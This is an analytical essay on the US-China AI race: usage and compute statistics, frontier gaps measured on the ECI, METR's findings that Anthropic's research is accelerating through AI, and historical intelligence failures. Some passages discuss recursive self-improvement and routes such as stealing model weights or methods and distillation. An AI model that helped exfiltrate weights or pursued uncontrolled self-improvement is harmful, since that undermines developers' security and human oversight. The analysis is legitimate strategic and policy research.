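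Dividing one by the other gives an average of about 700,000 tokens per user per day, roughly the length of five novels. People don't chat that much, so most of the traffic must come from software, such as agents that reread long instructions at every step or company programs that run documents through a model in bulk. CNAS reports that in March millions of Chinese users connected a program called OpenClaw to AI models so that it could do everyday tasks for them. This may explain some of the jump in the spring.

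The totals come from the National Data Administration, whose head, Liu Liehong, promotes tokens as a "settlement unit" for the AI economy. Zhang (2026) noted in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years* that no independent data were available to verify them. The totals are also hard to reconcile. The administration put the 2025 total at 21.1 quadrillion tokens, or about 58 trillion a day (Xinhua, *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025*, 2026). If daily use had grown at a steady percentage rate from 1 trillion to 100 trillion tokens over the year, it would have averaged only about 21 trillion. Either use rose sharply early in 2025 or the annual survey and the daily series count different things.

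Nobody appears to publish a comparable American total. Even if someone did, a token from a small, cheap model would count the same as one from Claude Fable 5.2.

Computing power is easier to compare because data centers are large and use a lot of electricity. The United States has 53.7 gigawatts of installed data center capacity and China has 31.9, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by JPMorganChase. These totals include data centers that do no AI work. JPMorganChase also repeats an estimate that up to 80% of Chinese data centers may be idle, but it comes from a March 2025 article, which predates most of the growth in token use. China's own figure for its AI computing power is 1,590 exaflops, according to People's Daily Online's *China's generative AI users top 600 mln* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The same chip performs several times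 as many calculations per second at low numerical precision as at high precision, so the total is hard to interpret without knowing which precision it assumes.

Totals and per-person figures can give opposite answers. The table uses the working-age populations that CSIS's figures imply, about 220 million in the United States and 977 million in China:

| Measure | United States, total | China, total | United States, per working-age person | China, per working-age person |
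|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI users, Microsoft, early 2026 | 69 million | 160 million | 31.3% | 16.4% |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 393,700 | 2,027,200 | 1.8 per thousand | 2.1 per thousand |
| Data-center capacity | 53.7 GW | 31.9 GW | 244 watts | 33 watts |

China has five times as many robots as the United States, but only slightly more for each working-age adult. Per-person figures better indicate how far AI could raise a country's productivity. Totals matter more for military production or for how much data a country's companies can collect.

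### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models make it harder to attribute AI use to one country. JPMorganChase cites an estimate that worldwide downloads of Chinese and American models became equal in 2025. But downloads don't show how much a model is used, since one download may serve a million customers or none, and a company that runs a model on its own servers does not have to tell anyone. CSIS notes that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. A survey would record this as an American firm using AI, even though the model is Chinese.

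Usage rankings have a similar problem. Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reports that Chinese models held the first six places in one worldwide ranking of AI use, but it doesn't name the ranking. If the ranking covers only one marketplace where programmers shop for cheap models, it leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

Counts of downloads and traffic are therefore better evidence of a country's influence abroad than of its AI use at home. DeepSeek's chatbot is popular in Africa, where partnerships with the Chinese company Huawei have helped it spread, according to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*. CNAS worries that the Chinese Communist Party gains leverage over countries that depend on Chinese models. That leverage could be important, but it doesn't mean that Chinese factories are using AI.

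### Military systems in service

Armed forces reveal the least about how widely they use AI. American military contracts are partly public, but they can be misleading. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on the Pentagon's classified networks and signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to The Cipher Brief (2026). A count of contracts would have included this as a major deployment, but the two sides then fell out because Anthropic would not lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

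A contract's terms can show more than its price about how a military can use AI. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons or equipment that must work when an enemy cuts the connection. But neither the terms nor the price show how many units use a system, how often they use it, or whether it works in combat.

Outsiders know even less about how China's military uses AI. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found that the People's Liberation Army is using DeepSeek to modernize its military health care, as any large hospital system might. In February 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, but the listing reflects an American judgment about their ties to the armed forces and isn't evidence of a weapon in service. Public Chinese tenders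 have the same weakness as American contracts, since they show only what a unit wants to buy.

Official statements mostly describe intentions. In January 2026 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy that said moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly, but The Cipher Brief says that the budget did not match it. The American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment says that China wants to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030, but neither it nor the strategy counts the AI systems in use.

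JPMorganChase finds no decisive, visible shift in the military balance so far. It sees gradual gains in intelligence, logistics and decision support, but these are hard to observe from outside. A headquarters that plans strikes twice as fast looks the same in a satellite photograph. The lack of visible change is therefore weak evidence that neither side has moved ahead.

### Does wide use matter more than the best model?

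Jeffrey Ding, whose marathon image Jackson borrows, has done much to develop the case for wide use. A technology with uses throughout the economy delivers its benefits only after many industries have reorganized around it, which takes years. Rivals usually learn to make the technology much sooner than that, so the country that spreads it best can gain more than the country that invented it. JPMorganChase cites Ding's point that in periods such as the Industrial Revolution, wide adoption could matter at least as much as leading-edge discovery.

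China's AI Plus program, which aims to put AI into every part of the economy, is based on similar reasoning. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 extends the program to science and government. CSIS describes China's strategy as a combination of investment in core industries, reliable open-source platforms, and deep integration of AI across the economy. Beijing expects cheap models that fit particular industries to bring benefits sooner than frontier models. Subsidies usually go to whole sectors so that firms compete with one another, and most competition for the subsidies is local.

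It is easy to confuse plans with results in official accounts of the program. In March 2026 Liu said he expected China's AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan ($1.4 trillion) by the end of 2030. People's Daily Online reported that the core AI industry was worth about 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. The larger figure is a forecast for a broader category, so the two don't show an eightfold rise.

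CSIS doubts that China has an advantage in diffusion at all. Relatively few Chinese firms use cloud computing, which makes their systems harder to upgrade. A firm on the cloud can switch to a new model in an afternoon, while one with its own servers may have to buy hardware first. Heavy competition also reduces the profits that could pay for new technology. In electric vehicles, another industry that China subsidized heavily, total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024.

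The main reply to Ding is that nobody can deploy a capability that doesn't exist yet. JPMorganChase argues that in most uses a much cheaper model that is 90% as capable will beat the frontier one. That is plausible for customer service, but much less so for long tasks, where small differences in reliability multiply. If a job has 32 steps, like the simulated break-in that British and American testers gave to Kimi K3, and any mistake ends it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 72% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 19%. The weaker model is about 96% as good at each step but too unreliable for the whole job.

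How long the follower lacks a capability therefore matters more than its average score, especially for cyberattacks, where the leader can use the capability immediately. CNAS also argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. A model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model does it better.

Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official quoted in The Cipher Brief, thinks that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to speed of deployment, operational data and integration with command systems. He is probably right about planning and logistics. In cyberattack, though, the standard for "good enough" keeps rising, because defenders also use the newest models to find and fix their own flaws.

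### Whether wide use brings a breakthrough closer

A lead in deployment could help a country's laboratories through revenue, data and operating experience. All three help less than they first appear to.

Some Chinese developers earned more in 20 days early in 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Liu. But they started from a low base and sell at low prices, and giving away model weights brings in less money than charging for access. American companies invested $490 billion in AI in 2025, compared with $98 billion for Chinese firms, JPMorganChase reports, and attracted 75% of the world's venture capital for AI, compared with 5%. Serving users can take more computing power over a model's lifetime than training it did. China can't buy enough advanced chips, so a lead in use may leave it fewer for building the next model and could slow its progress at the frontier.

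JPMorganChase argues that each deployment produces data and feedback that improve later models. This works best when the developer runs the service. A foreign firm that downloads Qwen and runs it privately normally sends nothing back to Alibaba, so China's open models spread quickly but return little data to their developers. CSIS expects sheer volume of use to bring advances in narrow fields. Data from two million factory robots could well help China build better robots, but are unlikely to produce a general advance that surprises Washington.

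By using AI, people learn where it fails and how to reorganize work around it, which mostly helps them use the next model. The use most likely to speed up AI research happens inside the laboratories, where a few thousand people write code and run experiments with AI agents. A laboratory could double its research speed without changing the national count of AI users.

A lead in deployment probably does more to shorten the time between a breakthrough and its effects. A cloud service can offer a better model to all its users on the day it is released, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon run more than half of the world's cloud infrastructure. An American breakthrough in software could therefore spread very fast. A Chinese breakthrough in robot control could be applied to far more machines already in place, although many would need new sensors or controllers first.

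## How a trailing state could pull ahead suddenly

The state that trails at the frontier, currently China, could plausibly pull ahead within months in four ways. Its laboratories could find a better training method, automate much of their research with AI, steal an American model or the methods behind it, or acquire far more computing power. The leader can do most of these things too, so some are more likely to widen the gap than to reverse it.

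### How big a jump it would take

At the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about 14 points a year, a seven-month gap is a little over 8 points (14 × 7/12 = 8.2). To take the lead with a single release, a Chinese laboratory would have to beat the best earlier Chinese model by more than that. Since the start of 2024, no release in Epoch AI's data has raised the world record or the Chinese record by 8 points. Some have come fairly close:

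| Release | Compared with | Jump in ECI points | Months of progress at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-mini, September 2024 | Best earlier model | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | o1-mini | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Best earlier Chinese model | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Best earlier Chinese model | 3.8 | 3.2 |

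GPT-4 probably made a larger jump in March 2023. It scored 13 points more than a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from that June, but Epoch's list starts in 2023 and lacks GPT-4's predecessors. The other figures are uncertain too. For example, the interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, so its jump over the 130-point record could have been anywhere from three to eight points.

The first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, together raised the record by 12.7 points in 96 days. If a Chinese laboratory started 8.2 points behind and made the same two advances while American companies improved at their usual pace, it would end up less than one point ahead, a lead of about three weeks.

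Rivals also caught up with those models quickly. DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-mini after 4.3 months, before any American company other than OpenAI had. Google passed the full o1 after 3.4 months, but the first Chinese model to pass it, from Alibaba, took 7.2 months. A Chinese laboratory that made a similar discovery could expect American companies to match it in three to six months, or later if it kept the method secret.

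On this record, a sudden breakthrough means gaining 8 points or more on the leader within a few months, then leading for perhaps half a year. That is long enough to matter in software, where scaling01 estimates that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles about every four months. At that rate, a seven-month lead means handling tasks more than three times as long.

### A new training method

A better method can raise scores in a single release, although the research behind it may take years. Individual companies have already gained about 6 points at once through better methods or larger models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the company's previous best model by 6.3 points in under three months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, by scaling01's estimate, was about 6 points above the company's best model from two months earlier. Anthropic attributed the gains to human research and kept the details private.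 Kimi K3 still scored below Claude Fable 5 because Moonshot had started so far behind.

This route gives a follower its best chance, because a good idea can make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI calls laboratories like MiniMax and Z.ai "compute-poor" and reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in one year as those two combined. Compute-poor laboratories have a strong reason to look for efficiency, and DeepSeek's efficiency shocked investors in January 2025. But a laboratory with more computing power can run more experiments, so it probably finds more ideas. It can also apply a published Chinese method with ten times the chips.

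Outsiders would see little before the first release. After that, the secret would not last long if the company published the model's weights, as most Chinese developers do. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) argue more generally that open innovation has made a technology's emergence less likely to come as a surprise, and that surprising uses of it are the greater risk. Their argument fits DeepSeek better than it fits a state program that publishes nothing.

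They still count DeepSeek as a strategic shock because it overturned the American assumption that China could not build competitive AI at scale. They call a surprise strategic if it invalidates planning assumptions and requires a major response, so whether an event qualifies depends partly on how officials react. A Chinese model could therefore be a strategic shock to the United States without taking the lead.

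### AI that speeds up AI research

Laboratories already use AI to write code, run experiments and analyze results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. In a possible last stage, models build and train their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

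The argument for an intelligence explosion is that each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose one generation takes six months to build and each new one halves the time for the next. Successive generations take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and any number of them fits within a year. But improvements may get harder to find. If each generation is twice as hard to build as the one before, the faster research only cancels the extra difficulty and every generation still takes six months. The dispute is about whether research speed or difficulty grows faster.

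The best evidence so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can finish. From August to October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they studied internal benchmark scores, computing budgets and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

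In the main measurement, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). A real speed-up seems likely, but a factor of two is a rough guess.

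METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. Staff reports suggest a much larger effect. In November 2025, Anthropic's heaviest AI users reported a median doubling of their own output, according to a forum post by wunan. By October 2026, staff with access to the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, and in a May review it had already criticized the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey (METR, 2026).

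People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster (IBM, *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*). Those tools were much weaker than today's. METR (2026) reported in February that the trial has become difficult to repeat because developers hold back tasks they would hate to do without AI.

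### Why chips may hold automated research back

Faster coding does not make experiments run faster. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that a team with AI can write and debug a test in hours instead of days, but still has to wait for computer time, power and clean data.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, expresses the limit with a formula borrowed from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

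speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If the number of chips stays the same, a laboratory needs 3.5 times the labor, including work by AI, to double its speed. A true twelvefold rise in productivity would make progress 3.9 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range, so the staff estimates are probably too high or chips matter more than the formula assumes. If the laboratory expands its research computing in step with its AI labor, it only has to double both to double its speed, and the added chips account for almost half of the speedup. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand both together. If it did, AI's share of the acceleration would be below 50%.

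METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't refute Tadepalli's argument, which concerns the chips that run experiments. However, METR found no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this finding, and its view of these limits changed several times during the work. Anthropic redacted the analysis, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so readers can't check it.

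Under both arguments, the leader has the advantage. If AI progress speeds up further progress, the leader gets the better AI research assistant first, and if chips are the limit, the leader has more of them. By Tadepalli's formula, a laboratory with a tenth of the research computing power needs 6.6 times the labor to progress at the same speed. Chinese laboratories stay close partly because they can follow American work, and they would lose that help once they took the lead.

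A trailing state could still automate research better than its rival. If it is G months behind and progresses k times as fast as the leader, it draws level after G / (k − 1) months. The table applies METR's range of speeds to a gap of seven months. It assumes that the other side keeps gaining 14 points a year and copies nothing:

| Speed of the accelerating side | If the follower accelerates: time to draw level | If the leader accelerates: forward-looking gap after a year |
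|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the other side's | 23 months | 10.6 months |
| 2 times | 7 months | 19 months |
| 3 times | 3.5 months | 31 months |

Doubling its pace of research is therefore not enough for a trailing state to achieve a sudden breakthrough, unless it hides its progress for all seven months.

It might be possible to hide such an acceleration. thezvi points out that public models alone give only weak evidence that Anthropic has accelerated. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration depends partly on three models that Anthropic trained between July and October but had not released. Without them, Anthropic had put the figure at about 1.7. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher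 figure plausible.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That judgment came almost four months later from people with access to internal data, and a foreign intelligence service would probably take longer to reach it.

### Stealing a model or its methods

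A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model without the years of research or the cost of training. The thief would have to reach the files, move a very large amount of data without setting off an alarm, and have enough chips to run the model. The theft might take days or weeks. Distillation needs no break-in, but it is slower and reproduces only some of the model's abilities.

Stealing a rival's model clearly favors the follower, which has more to gain from the other side's files. Theft alone can't put the follower ahead, though, because at best it yields a copy of the rival's strongest internal model, which may be months ahead of anything on the market. To take the lead, the follower would then have to improve the model faster than its rival or put it to use sooner.

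Methods are easier to transfer than model weights. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving others "a roadmap" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). If McCandlish is right, a trailing state could gain a useful part of the American lead from one document or one employee. It would still need to run its own experiments, and the shortage of chips would slow it down.

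Theft can also go undetected. The victim may not notice because it still has its files, and a government that used the stolen model only in secret would publish no scores for others to compare. The Soviet atomic bomb, first tested in August 1949, is a precedent. Soviet spies in the American bomb project had helped it along, and Langan Riekhof and Lin note that it came at least five years earlier than American intelligence had expected. The bomb ended the American monopoly but did not give the Soviet Union a lead.

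The United States might use the same route if it fell behind. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government prepare to "reverse engineer or steal" AGI technology if China develops it first.

### A jump in computing power

China could also gain chips quickly. It might buy or smuggle many more from abroad, make better ones at home, or order its companies to pool what they have. Pooling would be the fastest, perhaps taking weeks or months, because the chips already exist. But different kinds of chips in distant data centers are hard to combine in one training run, so a pool would probably be more useful for running many separate experiments.

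By Tadepalli's formula, a laboratory with ten times the research computing power makes software progress 2.8 times as fast. A laboratory that had been progressing as fast as the leader but was seven months behind would then catch up in about four months. Larger training runs could shorten this further. But a Chinese start-up would need roughly a tenfold increase just to match Anthropic's spending, and the United States has more data-center capacity to pool. In 2024 the essayist Gwern set out, for the sake of argument, an extreme skeptical case in which removing all American chip sanctions would not change the big picture.

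This is the easiest route to see coming. New data centers need land, power lines and large orders of equipment, and usually take many months to build. Pooling existing chips would be harder to spot, though the companies that gave up their chips might release fewer models or serve customers more slowly.

A trailing state probably can't pull ahead suddenly by one route alone, but it could by combining several. Stealing a model could close the 8-point gap in a day, and pooling chips could then let the thief progress faster than the victim. The state would have to carry out a secret theft and a large program at the same time, and each would add to the risk of discovery. This is still the most credible way for a trailing state to go from seven months behind to clearly ahead within half a year.

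### Would a breakthrough bring power at once?

Those who expect a decisive first-mover advantage base their view on the speed of automated research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict it could compress many years of progress into months. If research ran ten times as fast as today, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of progress at the present rate. The follower would face systems several generations ahead of its own. The leader could find flaws in its rival's networks faster than the rival could repair them, and use its lead in AI research to extend its lead in everything else.

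This case depends on the acceleration lasting longer than the method stays secret. If the follower copies the method after four months, it accelerates too, and the leader's advantage is whatever it gained in those four months. A tenfold pace is also far beyond what METR found. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

CNAS's paper makes the case against a decisive advantage. A state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which could prove unworkable in some cases, and the systems would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. The paper also allows, as Edelman did, that nobody may be able to tell when AGI has arrived, so the first state to reach it might not know that it had a lead to use.

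Historically, countries have mostly been slow to turn new technologies into an advantage. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the printing press took about 50 years to spread across Europe after the first full book, and that most American households had no electric light until almost 70 years after Edison's bulb. They add that recent technologies such as smartphones and language models have spread much faster. The American nuclear monopoly is stronger evidence against a first-mover advantage. It lasted four years and involved a weapon that plainly worked, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from consolidating its control of Eastern Europe or building its own bomb.

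New weapons, factories and power plants still take years to build, even with a perfect design, and rivals can watch much of the construction. Cyberattack is the main exception because a government can copy software, unlike bombs, at almost no cost and use it without a test that everyone can detect.

A shortage of chips would limit what China could do with a breakthrough. Each copy of a model needs computing power to run, so a Chinese laboratory that reached AGI could use fewer copies for research, industry or military planning than an American company could. China would therefore probably need longer than the United States to turn the same lead into economic or military strength. The shortage would matter least in cyberattacks, where a modest number of copies might be enough.

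## How uncertain estimates turn into fear of a rival's breakthrough

An invented example shows why two officials can accept the same estimate of the American lead and fear China to very different degrees. Suppose analysts put the lead at seven months, and their errors follow a bell curve, with small errors common and large ones rare. The standard deviation gives the width of the curve. About two times in three, the true lead lies within one standard deviation of the estimate. The chance that China is really ahead is the share of the curve below zero:

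chance that China is ahead = Φ(−estimated lead / standard deviation)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Standard deviation | Chance that China is really ahead | Lead that would cut the chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1% | 7 months |
| 5 months | 8% | 12 months |
| 7 months | 16% | 16 months |

The estimated lead is seven months in every row, but the chance of being behind rises from 1% in the first row to 16% in the last. An official who finds 16% unacceptable can ask for measurement with less than half the error, or for a lead of 16 months instead of seven. Either would bring the chance back to about 1%.

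How much a small chance should matter depends on the stakes. A precaution that would fully protect the United States is worth buying if the chance of falling behind, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the price. The loss has to be about 100 times the price if the chance is 1%, and about six times if it is 16%. Someone who thinks falling behind would be a national catastrophe can therefore reasonably worry about a 1% chance.

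The bell curve also leaves out the possibility that worries people most, a secret program. If there is a 3% chance that a hidden Chinese project has already caught up, the total chance of being behind rises from 1% to about 4%, assuming a standard deviation of three months. Even perfect benchmarks would only lower it to 3%.

Officials rarely have a standard deviation to work with. They do have memories of earlier estimates, some of them very bad.

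### Four estimates that failed

In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Nobody in the United States knew how far the Germans had got or how hard a bomb would be to build. Estimates from 1939 and 1940 of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses this and other cases to illustrate a model of how rivals trade safety for speed, and cites the uncertainty about Germany as part of the reason the American government pressed ahead. By 1944 the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, had cost 0.4% of the country's GDP.

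Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. In November 1944 an Allied scientific mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed this, but the Americans carried on and tested their first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. In 1947 Newsweek quoted Einstein as saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

Of the four cases, this one most resembles the fear of a secret Chinese AGI project, since Washington had no German product to test. It fits China's companies poorly, because they sell their models and so reveal the minimum that the country can do. The bomb was also a "decisive strategic technology", in the Lowy Institute's phrase, and AI may not be one.

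The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Langan Riekhof and Lin say this was at least five years earlier than American intelligence expected, but the memorandum they cite implies a gap of about four years. In that memorandum, sent to President Truman in July 1948, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter called mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest that was remotely possible. The analysts' range was too narrow, since the test came most of a year before even the earliest date.

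The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, helped push the United States toward the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952. The Soviet Union tested one in 1953. The case resembles AI in that the follower had help from spies and moved faster than the leader thought possible. But American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the 1949 test within a week, whereas a stronger AI model leaves no trace until somebody uses it.

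The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Each government knew the other had a satellite program, but Washington underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. The United States launched its own satellite only four months later, after a failed attempt in December, but the American reaction was much larger than this small gap. Eisenhower gave the delayed Vanguard satellite project priority again, and in 1958 the government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which still funds military research as DARPA. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that everyone had thought a satellite possible, but Americans had not expected the seemingly "backward" Soviet Union to get there first. Sputnik is probably the best historical match for the shocks in AI so far, because the rival demonstrated its ability in public and the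 two sides were only months apart.

The missile gap was a mistake in the opposite direction. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about 40. Khrushchev's government had hoped the boast would make the United States give way, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it set off a rapid American buildup.

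Learning the truth did not end the buildup. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, about 25 times as many as in 1961. As with the German bomb, fear helped start a program that continued after the fear had passed, because it had gained money, staff and other purposes. An American AI program that began in response to a supposed Chinese breakthrough might also continue after the breakthrough turned out to be imaginary.

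A company that picks and publishes its own benchmark scores can exaggerate its strength, somewhat as Khrushchev did when he boasted that the Soviet Union was producing missiles like sausages, although outsiders can run the model and check. Analysts could count Soviet missiles once they had good photographs of the launch sites, but no photograph shows how capable an AI model is.

Washington underestimated its rival's progress in 1949 and 1957 and overestimated it in the other two cases, so these four cases are no guide to which way today's estimates are wrong. They are also weak evidence of how often such estimates fail, since people study them because the estimates failed.

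### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 model AI's "Sputnik moment." Nvidia's fall a week after the release in January 2025 was the biggest one-day loss in the history of the American stock market, according to 80,000 Hours. On Epoch AI's scores, R1 ranked above OpenAI's o1-mini, which was 4.3 months old, and below the full o1, which was about five weeks old. Measuring the gap by the ages of these two models, as scaling01 did for Kimi K3, puts R1 between 1.1 and 4.3 months behind. The true gap was probably closer to 4.3 months, because Epoch AI's own analysis never found a gap below four months from 2023 to 2025.

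OpenAI had estimated its lead quite well. Katrina Mulligan, who manages the company's ties with the military and intelligence agencies, said at a conference in June 2025 that OpenAI had briefed senior officials, some of them on the National Security Council, before it released its first reasoning model (The Washington Times, 2025). It told them it thought it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek replicated the breakthrough five months later. Mulligan said the "jarring moment" came because the first laboratory to do so was Chinese, not American.

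The officials had an accurate estimate and were still shocked. OpenAI had told them how long its lead over everyone would last, but nobody seems to have expected a Chinese company to end it. A more precise estimate would not have helped. The Americans followed the Soviet Union within four months of Sputnik in 1957, whereas in 2025 they went first and the Chinese followed within about four months. In both cases, one public event overturned a low opinion of the rival.

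That low opinion also explains part of the impression that China has been closing in. When the United States first restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, some experts thought American technology was at least three years ahead, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). On Epoch AI's scores, the frontier gap was never more than 14 months from 2023 on. China did catch up somewhat, but Washington's initial estimate was also probably much too high, so correcting it looked like further Chinese progress.

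Within a week of Kimi K3's release in July 2026, Chow reported that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" and that this had surprised many in Washington. Chow writes for the South China Morning Post. Alibaba owns the newspaper, and its own new model was part of the story. "Weeks" fits the Artificial Analysis index but not the ECI, which put the gap at more than four months. News reports had little room for both figures and favored the shorter one because it made a better headline.

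After the release, policymakers in Washington asked how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to spread American AI abroad. These questions were worth asking in any case, but they were urgent if the American lead had shrunk to weeks. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," said Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the competition at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

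Two months later The Korea Times reported that Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth place, and in the same report Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, still described the gap as "narrow and fragile". On September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models. The accusation may well be correct, but newer American models had already begun to widen the lead again by then. Officials often plan measures during a shock and put them into effect after the gap has changed.

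### How large a lead would be enough?

Qian argued in December 2026 that Americans' fear of China has little to do with such numbers. Qian attributes the fear's persistence to a set of supposed Chinese advantages, the "but China" bundle, which people cite to argue against regulating AI in the United States. According to these arguments, China's talent, electricity and data will let it speed up later. Its commercial success, popular open-weight models and wide adoption mean either that it is already winning or that the United States must not lose its one remaining advantage.

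Three kinds of mistake sustain these fears. People confuse ambitions with achievements, for example when they read a central government plan as a description of what Chinese companies can do. They also mistake resources for useful capabilities and treat single examples as typical of the whole field.

The claim that Chinese AI researchers are returning home in large numbers rests on individual examples. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both came back from the United States. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. These figures weaken the claim, but they don't cover people who never left China, and 80,000 Hours reports that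 more and more of the country's top graduates now stay.

Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that China generates less per person than the United States. The per-person comparison is weak, since a data center needs a large supply in one place regardless of how many people share the grid. Qian's point about the shortage of advanced chips and memory is much stronger, since a slowdown in the United States would not relieve that shortage.

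The way models are trained gives reason to doubt the supposed advantage in data. Models learn from huge amounts of raw text in pre-training, then from specialized examples and tasks in post-training. Laboratories in both countries pre-train on much the same internet, of which only about 1.1% is in Chinese, and China's big platforms close their content to outsiders. Laboratories have also shifted effort toward post-training. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 67% of their combined computing power for pre-training in early 2024 and would use 7% by late 2026, while the share for post-training would rise from 5% to 55%. Chinese laboratories still buy much of the specialized data that post-training needs.

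Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, suggests in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that a lead is the set of tasks a skilled user can do with one country's AI and not with the other's. By that definition both countries lead, because American models can do harder work and users can run strong Chinese models on private computers without anyone's permission. An observer who looks only at what the rival alone can do will always find grounds for alarm.

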